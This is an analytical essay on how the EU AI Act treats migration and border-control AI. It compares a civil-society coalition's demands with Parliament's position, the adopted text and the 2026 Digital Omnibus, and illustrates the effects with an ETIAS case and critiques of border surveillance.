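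The scientific objection is more serious than one journalist's experience. Researchers have questioned whether facial movements reliably reveal emotions, and a nervous or traumatised person may look deceptive while telling the truth. Frontex itself called the performance of AVATAR, a similar system, "dubious" because of possible algorithmic bias. The Commission answered that iBorderCtrl was only research, but a communications plan showed that the project's partners hoped to encourage legal reforms that would let border authorities use such technology.

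The coalition also wanted to ban biometric categorisation, which sorts people into groups by their faces, voices or behaviour. Germany's migration office has used dialect software on asylum seekers since 2017. The applicant describes a picture for two minutes, and the program estimates how closely the speech matches various dialects. It recognises more than 90 languages, but it classifies speech in an unsupported language as a similar one, which could make an honest applicant appear to come from the wrong country.

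Remote biometric identification means comparing the faces of people in a camera's view with a watch-list, usually without their cooperation. In 2019 the Italian city of Como installed six cameras for this purpose near its railway station, after hundreds of migrants whom the Swiss had turned back took shelter in a nearby park. Italy's data protection authority ordered the city to suspend the system in 2020. A year later the authority ruled against SARI Real-Time, a system the interior ministry had planned to use on people disembarking from boats.

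A ban in the AI Act would add protection, even though existing law had worked in both rulings. The authority's objections to SARI included the lack of a legal basis for processing people's faces. A government can try to supply one by passing a law, and a ban in the AI Act would make that much harder.

### The argument in Euronews

Smith argued the case under her own name in April 2023, in *As AI Act vote nears*, a Euronews opinion article she wrote with Chander shortly before Parliament's committees voted. The article begins with the many uses of AI in migration and then turns to street policing. Police in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden could take fingerprints from people they stopped, to check their immigration status. Greece planned to give officers face-scanning devices.

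An officer cannot tell by looking whether a passer-by has a residence permit. Chander and Smith say that authorities often go by race, ethnicity and skin colour instead. If police use scanners to find more undocumented people, they will stop more people who look foreign, and many of those will be citizens. This is the best part of the article because it explains how a tool of migration control can harm people who have never migrated.

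The article gives no figures for how much scanners increase stops. The joint amendments of 2022 cite a British study which found that, relative to population, police scanned 48 Arabic people and 14 Black people for every white person of North European appearance. That disparity is huge, but showing that scanners made it worse would require comparing stops before and after officers received them. Scanners could still plausibly have this effect, because they make each check quicker. The Commission itself acknowledged in 2021 that new measures for border areas could increase the risk of racial profiling.

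Smith and Chander then turn to Smith's older, broader complaint that the EU passes laws to protect fundamental rights and then ignores them for migrants, citing the planned expansion of Eurodac as the example. They call this a double standard and say it "should be called what it is: racism".

The double standard is easy to show, since the Commission had proposed to exempt the EU's migration databases from rules that would otherwise apply to them. Calling it racism requires more argument, because the exemption depends on the database and not on anybody's race. ETIAS, for example, will screen white Americans and Australians too. The charge is more convincing as a claim about effects. People from poorer, mostly non-white countries are more likely to need a visa or to claim asylum, and street checks also affect their relatives and neighbours with EU passports. The article does not establish that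 officials intended these effects, but its argument does not depend on intent.

Chander and Smith's demands do not quite match their reasoning. They ask for bans on discriminatory profiling in migration procedures and on forecasting used for pushbacks, but only for high-risk rules on handheld scanners, the subject of their most developed argument. Those rules could make scanners more accurate and require records of their use, but even a perfectly accurate scanner would not prevent an officer from stopping only Black people.

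There are reasons to accept the lesser demand of high-risk status. The draft Act did not address these scanners, so that status would have been a gain. Police also use them for ordinary identity checks that few people would want to forbid. The coalition's proposed impact assessment might help more than technical standards if it made police forces examine whom they stop.

### Safeguards or bans

The Commission argued in the Act's recitals that differing national rules would fragment the market and leave operators unsure of the law. It therefore wanted "a consistent and high level of protection throughout the Union" (recitals printed beside the European Parliament's amendments in its *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023). An exemption for the EU's own databases is hard to reconcile with that aim.

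The Commission gave a more practical reason in slides it showed to an expert group of interior ministries and police forces. According to Kilpatrick and Jones, its aims in home affairs were to reduce the administrative burden on authorities and to avoid delaying the large IT systems. It also wanted to limit disclosure to protect public security and the secrecy of investigations. By then the EU had invested heavily in the technology. Statewatch counted 51 research projects on AI for asylum and border control since 2007, at a cost of €341 million.

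National governments wanted even more leeway. Statewatch's *Police AI needs strict limits and controls, warn civil society organisations*, a September 2023 statement that PICUM signed, opposes the Council's plans to leave national security outside the Act, spare police and migration authorities from some duties to register their systems publicly, and relax some rules on human oversight. The Council did strengthen the proposal in places. A 2021 compromise text extended the ban on exploiting vulnerable people to those who are vulnerable because of their social or economic situation.

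A better argument for safeguards than the one about paperwork is that somebody has to decide which travellers to question, and an official who relies on instinct may discriminate as much as software does, without leaving logs for an auditor to examine. In *The EU's AI Act and its Human Rights Impacts on People Crossing Borders*, Molnar (2022) supported several bans but still saw some value in the high-risk label because it opened a discussion about how to regulate these tools.

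The coalition replied that safeguards cannot fix some uses of AI. In the joint amendments, it argued that migrants cannot see the criteria behind a risk score, have almost no means of challenging it, and may face detention or deportation as a result. It held that better data would not help, because it is wrong to judge a person by the record of a group. Amnesty International, a coalition member, likewise said that no technical fix could make remote biometric identification compatible with human rights law.

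This reply is strongest against lie detectors. If the score does not measure honesty, an officer who reviews it is worse informed than one who never saw it. More accurate live facial recognition would produce fewer false matches, but it would also make the surveillance of everyone else more effective.

The reply is weaker on risk assessment. EU visa rules already openly treat people differently by nationality, so an objection to judging people by group applies to the visa system as much as to the software. Some coalition members would probably accept that conclusion, but it would mean demanding much more than an amendment to the AI Act. Secrecy is a more specific problem, which disclosure could partly fix. Safeguards can replace a ban only if outsiders can check them, so the Council weakened its own side's best argument by resisting public registration.

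Officials could also have done more to show that they needed the tools. Germany's migration office spent €11.2 million between 2017 and 2019 on software that analysed asylum seekers' phones. In 98% of cases the results agreed with what the applicants had said about themselves. The other 2% may include some real deceptions, but that is a low yield for reading through so many people's private data.

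### What Parliament accepted

The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The text kept the main protections that two committees had approved on 11 May.

| The coalition's demand | Parliament's position |
|---|---|
| Ban automated risk assessment in migration | Not adopted, though a ban on predictive policing covered some profiling |
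| Ban forecasting used to stop people moving | Not adopted; high-risk rules instead |
| Ban emotion recognition and lie detectors | Adopted, including at borders |
| Ban biometric categorisation | Adopted for sensitive characteristics |
| Ban remote biometric identification at borders | Adopted for live use in public places; later searches of footage allowed only for serious crime, with a judge's permission |
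| High-risk rules for handheld scanners and border surveillance | Adopted |
| Apply the Act to the EU's databases | Adopted, with four years to comply |
| Public registration and impact assessments | Adopted for public authorities using high-risk systems |

Pingen's *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (2023) notes that the sensitive characteristics included citizenship status, which made that ban directly relevant to migrants. The protection against live facial recognition was less certain at borders, because it depended on what counts as a public place. The September statement urged negotiators to reject a Council recital on this point and to include border areas explicitly. Access Now's *Historic vote in the European Parliament* (2023) objected to a new clause in the high-risk rules that would let companies assess for themselves whether their systems were high-risk.

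Rodelli said that Parliament had called for a society free of mass surveillance, but that the missing bans showed the EU did not seek to protect fundamental rights when the people concerned were migrants. In PICUM's statement, Smith was more positive about the committee vote. She called the high-risk rules for handheld scanners "incredibly important" and those for forecasting "good news", but insisted that forecasts that could facilitate pushbacks be banned without exception. She welcomed the inclusion of the databases but feared that legislators would use the four-year delay to weaken the safeguards.

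After the Act had passed, Smith said that Parliament's position had reflected "a large number of our coalition's demands". That is fair, although Parliament had adopted neither of the two bans that she and Chander asked for in Euronews. It had adopted the high-risk rules for scanners that they wanted.

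## What the adopted AI Act does for migrants, and what has followed

The text that the European Parliament adopted on 13 March 2024 protects migrants much less than the version Parliament had asked for nine months earlier. In negotiations with national governments, Parliament gave up the ban on lie detectors at borders, the high-risk rules for migration forecasting, and public registration of the AI that migration authorities use. Smith told the European AI & Society Fund that the final text was "a disappointment in many ways", but that the campaigners had "laid the groundwork" for the longer-term advocacy and resistance they would need.

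*A dangerous precedent*, the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition's joint response to the vote, was harsher. PICUM signed it while Smith was deputy director, but the text does not name her. The table below compares the coalition's main demands with the adopted law. Annex III is the Act's list of high-risk uses.

| The coalition's demand | The adopted Act |
|---|---|
| Ban automated risk assessment in migration | No ban; high-risk (Annex III, point 7(b)) |
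| Ban forecasting used to stop people moving | No ban, and not on the high-risk list |
| Ban emotion recognition and lie detectors | Ban only at work and in education (Article 5(1)(f)); lie detectors at borders high-risk (Annex III, point 7(a)) |
| Ban biometric categorisation | Ban for race, religion and a few other traits (Article 5(1)(g)) |
| Ban remote biometric identification at borders | No ban at border control (Article 5(1)(h), recital 19); high-risk |
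| High-risk rules for handheld scanners and border surveillance | Mostly adopted (Annex III, point 7(d)) |
| Apply the Act to the EU's databases | Adopted, but with a deadline of 31 December 2030 (Article 111(1)) |
| Public registration | Registration in a non-public section (Article 49(4)) |
| Impact assessments, explanations and remedies | Adopted, with exceptions (Articles 27, 85 and 86) |

### Bans that mostly miss migration control

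Article 5 of the Act contains no general exemption for migration authorities, so the coalition's statement that the Act's bans "do not extend to the migration context" is too strong if taken literally. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the Commission published guidelines on them that month. *Migration, asylum and border control management*, a page from the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, describes two ways a border authority could break the bans. A tool that ranks visa applicants could amount to social scoring if it judged their general behaviour over time and across unrelated settings. A risk score could also be illegal if it predicted crime in a way that Article 5 prohibits, mainly by relying on profiling alone.

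An ordinary visa risk score does neither. The Service Desk discusses software that infers from a traveller's recent online searches whether they are likely to migrate irregularly. The Commission regards this as high-risk but normally legal. So the coalition is right that in practice the bans leave nearly all the systems it was worried about in use.

Its best example is the lie detector. Employers and schools may not use AI to read the emotions of staff or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons, but border guards may use it on asylum seekers, who have far more to lose. One of the Service Desk's examples of a permitted high-risk system analyses what a traveller says and does in an interview and gives the officer a "supplementary credibility indicator". The high-risk rules do require suppliers to document how accurate their systems are, and honest tests might show that a lie detector is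 inaccurate. But that protection depends on the quality of the supplier's tests, whereas a ban would not.

The ban on live facial recognition does not cover border control, for two reasons. It applies only to law enforcement, and only in places open to the public, which under recital 19 do not include border control areas. Fathallah (2026), in *The EU AI Act and the violent logics of border AI*, describes this as an exclusion of "border zones", which is broader than the recital's wording. A passport hall is outside the ban, but a railway station in a border town, such as Como's, should still count as a public place when police use live facial recognition there.

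Migrants lost less protection on biometric categorisation. The final ban leaves out citizenship status, which Parliament's version had covered. The Service Desk treats software that guesses an asylum seeker's region of origin from recorded speech as high-risk rather than prohibited, so Germany may keep using its dialect program.

### What counts as high-risk

The coalition is less reliable on the high-risk list. It says the list leaves out "biometric identification systems, fingerprint scanners, or forecasting tools". This is true of forecasting. According to the Service Desk, the list doesn't cover software that anticipates migration flows from aggregate data, as long as nobody can identify individuals from the data.

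It is mostly wrong about biometric identification. Annex III lists remote biometric identification in its first point. According to a summary by eu-LISA (2024), the agency that runs the EU's databases, the seventh point covers AI for "detecting, recognising or identifying natural persons" in migration and border control, except for verifying travel documents. The Service Desk's examples include live facial recognition at border crossings and surveillance towers that alert patrols to people approaching.

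Fingerprint scanners are harder to classify. A handheld scanner that officers use to identify someone for immigration control seems to fit the wording, if its matching software counts as AI. A scanner that police use for general identity checks might not. The Commission had published no guidance when the coalition wrote its statement, so some pessimism was reasonable. But Smith and Chander had asked in Euronews for high-risk rules on these scanners, and the final text includes most of what they asked for.

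Suppliers of high-risk systems have much the same duties as in the Commission's draft, such as managing risks and checking data for bias, but the authorities using the systems have more duties than the draft gave them. They must appoint competent staff to oversee the system, assess its effect on fundamental rights before first use, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them. Anyone can complain to a supervisory authority, which for migration will usually be the national data protection authority.

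So the coalition overstates its case when it says that legislators exempted migration authorities from "the most important rules and safeguards". But it is correct that these authorities get special treatment. For example, two people must normally confirm a remote biometric match before anyone acts on it, but a country can exempt migration authorities by law if it considers this check disproportionate.

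The examples also show how easily a supplier can avoid high-risk status if its system only performs a narrow or preparatory task. The Service Desk thinks this could apply to software that searches a person's phone and extracts all the location data about their journey without favouring any of it. Software that then compares the data with the person's story is high-risk. This seems backwards for privacy, since extracting years of someone's movements is a serious intrusion whether or not a program draws conclusions from them.

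Cars raise a similar problem. Software that flags a named traveller because a journey took unusually long is high-risk, but software that flags the car for a technical inspection is not, even if border guards then routinely check the passengers. The distinction makes sense when guards are looking for a stolen vehicle, but an authority could try to avoid the rules by saying it is checking cars when it is really interested in the people inside.

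The European Commission may still change some of this. It published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the consultation ran until 23 July, and the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. The draft is not binding, though national authorities will probably follow it.

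### Secrecy, national security and exports

Suppliers and public authorities must register most high-risk systems in an EU database that anyone can search. Article 49(4) puts the entries for migration systems in a secure section that only the Commission and certain supervisory authorities can access. These entries are also shorter, and migration authorities, unlike other public bodies, do not have to include a summary of their impact assessment.

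The coalition goes too far when it says that nobody outside government, including migrants, campaigners and reporters, will be able to find out where authorities use AI. The laws behind ETIAS and Eurodac are public, and authorities still have to inform people when AI assists decisions about them. The secrecy matters more for national tools that no published law describes. A lawyer who doesn't know that a migration office has bought a new risk tool will have trouble asking the right questions about it.

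The coalition also overstates the national security exclusion, calling it a "blanket exemption" that could in theory cover any matter of migration or policing. Article 2(3), as reproduced in AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), excludes only systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. A visa tool that also looks for overstayers does not meet that condition. But governments initially decide what counts as national security, and people who never learn about a system cannot dispute that decision. The danger of abuse that the coalition identifies is therefore real, even though the law doesn't permit it.

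The criticism about exports is right. The Act regulates systems that companies sell or people use in the EU, and it does not stop a European company from selling a banned system abroad. The EU's separate export rules require licences for some surveillance technology, but they do not follow the Act's list of bans.

### A traveller flagged by ETIAS

Suppose a 25-year-old Brazilian builder wants to visit his sister in Lisbon for a month. He does not need a visa, so under ETIAS he would fill in an online form and pay €20. His age, occupation and home city match a screening rule based on past overstays, and the software passes his application to an official.

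This cannot happen yet because ETIAS has not launched. The EU had planned to launch it in the last quarter of 2026, but Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported in August that the delay was now indefinite. Corry's *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (2026) attributes the delay to the Entry/Exit System, the new register of border crossings. By mid-October the EU had announced no new date, and Rowland's *ETIAS* (2026) described a launch in 2026 as unlikely.

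The Act may not apply to the screening, because software that only follows rules written by people is not AI under the Act. The Service Desk discusses a very similar arrangement, in which AI calculates overstay rates by route and season and an ordinary program applies them to named travellers. Neither part is high-risk alone, but the Commission considers the combination high-risk. Another of its examples, automated risk flags "during travel authorisation or visa processing", closely matches ETIAS. But if officials wrote the screening rules from ordinary statistics, the Act might give the builder no protection.

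If AI does help produce the rules, the suppliers would have to test for bias, and the authorities would have to assess the effect on applicants' rights and put trained people in charge of the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor would oversee the EU agencies involved.

All this could take years to reach the builder. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, AI in the EU's large databases has until 31 December 2030 to comply if a supplier placed it on the market, or an authority put it into service, before 2 August 2027. If ETIAS started in the spring of 2027, officials could use the flags for more than three and a half years before the high-risk duties applied. The delay does not apply to the bans. If ETIAS started after 2 December 2027, the duties could apply at once, unless the authorities successfully argued that a contractor had delivered the software earlier.

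Until then the builder would depend on the ETIAS law and data protection law. An official has to assess his case individually and cannot refuse him just because he matched a rule. If he is refused, he must receive the ground and can appeal. He can also ask for his personal data.

Once the AI Act's duties apply, the authority should also tell him that it uses a high-risk system. If it refuses him, Article 86 entitles him to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision, unless another law restricts that right. He might learn that software flagged him as a possible overstayer, but he probably couldn't find out which exact rule it applied or how many other Brazilian builders that rule had flagged. He also could not look the system up in the public register. Article 86 would be of little use to him if the official approved his trip after a long delay, because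 the decision itself would be in his favour.

### The Digital Omnibus

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force six days before that date, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including migration.

The legislators gave two main reasons for changing the date: the technical standards that suppliers need to show compliance were late, and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that supervise the system. They argued that keeping the old date would have raised costs considerably, and that the amendment would make compliance easier without reducing the level of protection.

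The first reason is a good one for a company that doesn't know how regulators will judge its accuracy tests, but it is much weaker for the duties of public authorities. A migration office doesn't need a technical standard to tell applicants that it uses AI. Despite the recitals, delaying protection by 16 months also lowers it for those 16 months.

The Omnibus kept the deadline of 31 December 2030 for the EU's large databases but changed which other systems used by public authorities get extra time. Systems in service or on the market by a cut-off date have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly before then. The Omnibus moved that cut-off from August 2026 to the new start date of the high-risk duties. A national migration office can therefore install a risk tool in November 2027 and use it for almost three years without meeting those duties. Later copies of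 the same model also qualify, so authorities that dislike the rules have an incentive to buy early.

Another amendment changes how equality bodies and other defenders of fundamental rights obtain documents about AI systems. They are to request the documents from the supervisory authority, which can get them from the supplier or user if necessary. These bodies keep any powers they have under other laws. For migration systems, such requests may be the most useful way around the non-public register, so long as the supervisory authority responds promptly.

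The Omnibus also banned AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026. Neither concerns migration, but they show that the EU can reopen Article 5 quickly when enough governments want to.

In January 2026, when the Omnibus was still a proposal, Fathallah quoted civil society critics who called the Commission's simplification plans "a euphemism for deregulation" and feared they would weaken already inadequate protections. The "euphemism" remark was aimed at a wider package that also dealt with data protection law. By then, the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition was concentrating on deportation. PICUM's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes its work with the coalition against the proposed Return Regulation, which they said would spread migrants' data to countries outside the EU and bring more technology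 into detention centres.

### Looking at the systems together

Fathallah, a researcher at Cambridge, has a more basic objection to the Act. Fathallah thinks lawyers and campaigners, who usually ask whether it puts each tool in the right category, miss what the tools have in common. In Fathallah's view, they all take data from people who can hardly refuse, use it to act against movements that have not happened yet, and let authorities experiment on migrants in ways they would not try on citizens.

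Suppose, for example, that a coastguard has a forecast that many boats will leave a certain beach next week. It moves a surveillance drone there, the drone finds a boat, and a patrol forces the boat back. The high-risk rules don't cover the forecast, but they do cover the drone's software, so its supplier has to document how well it detects people. Better detection would make the pushback easier. Pushbacks are illegal under other laws, but the AI Act doesn't require anyone to examine the forecast and the drone as parts of one operation.

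The Commission has partly met this criticism by treating a statistical model and a rules engine as one high-risk system when they jointly produce flags on named people. The impact assessment must also describe the process in which an authority will use a system, and a conscientious authority could consider the forecast there. Fathallah is wrong to suggest that the Act lowers the risk category of individual risk assessment along with forecasting, because Annex III expressly lists individual risk assessment. Two of Fathallah's three proposals, stricter rules for predictive tools and an end to the secrecy exemptions, would themselves amend the existing categories. The third, a right to opt out of data collection "where appropriate", would be a bigger change, but it needs much more detail before anyone could apply it at a border, where officials have to establish who people are.

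The Protect Not Surveil coalition's *Digital Borders Exposed* is an interactive website where visitors can search for surveillance technology by place, type, legal basis or political purpose. The coalition counts laws, public money, private investment and political narratives, as well as machines, as part of the surveillance infrastructure. Access Now's *Shadowy surveillance*, by Wajd and Rodelli, separately maps the companies that build this infrastructure and profit from it.

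Silvia Carta contributed to Digital Borders Exposed for PICUM, alongside Rodelli, Berthélémy, Derya Ozkul of the University of Warwick and two others. Smith had left PICUM by then and is not credited. The website is a campaigning project, and its account of political purposes gives the coalition's view. Its descriptions of technologies and laws are easier to check, and they give lawyers and journalists some of the information the Act keeps out of the public register.
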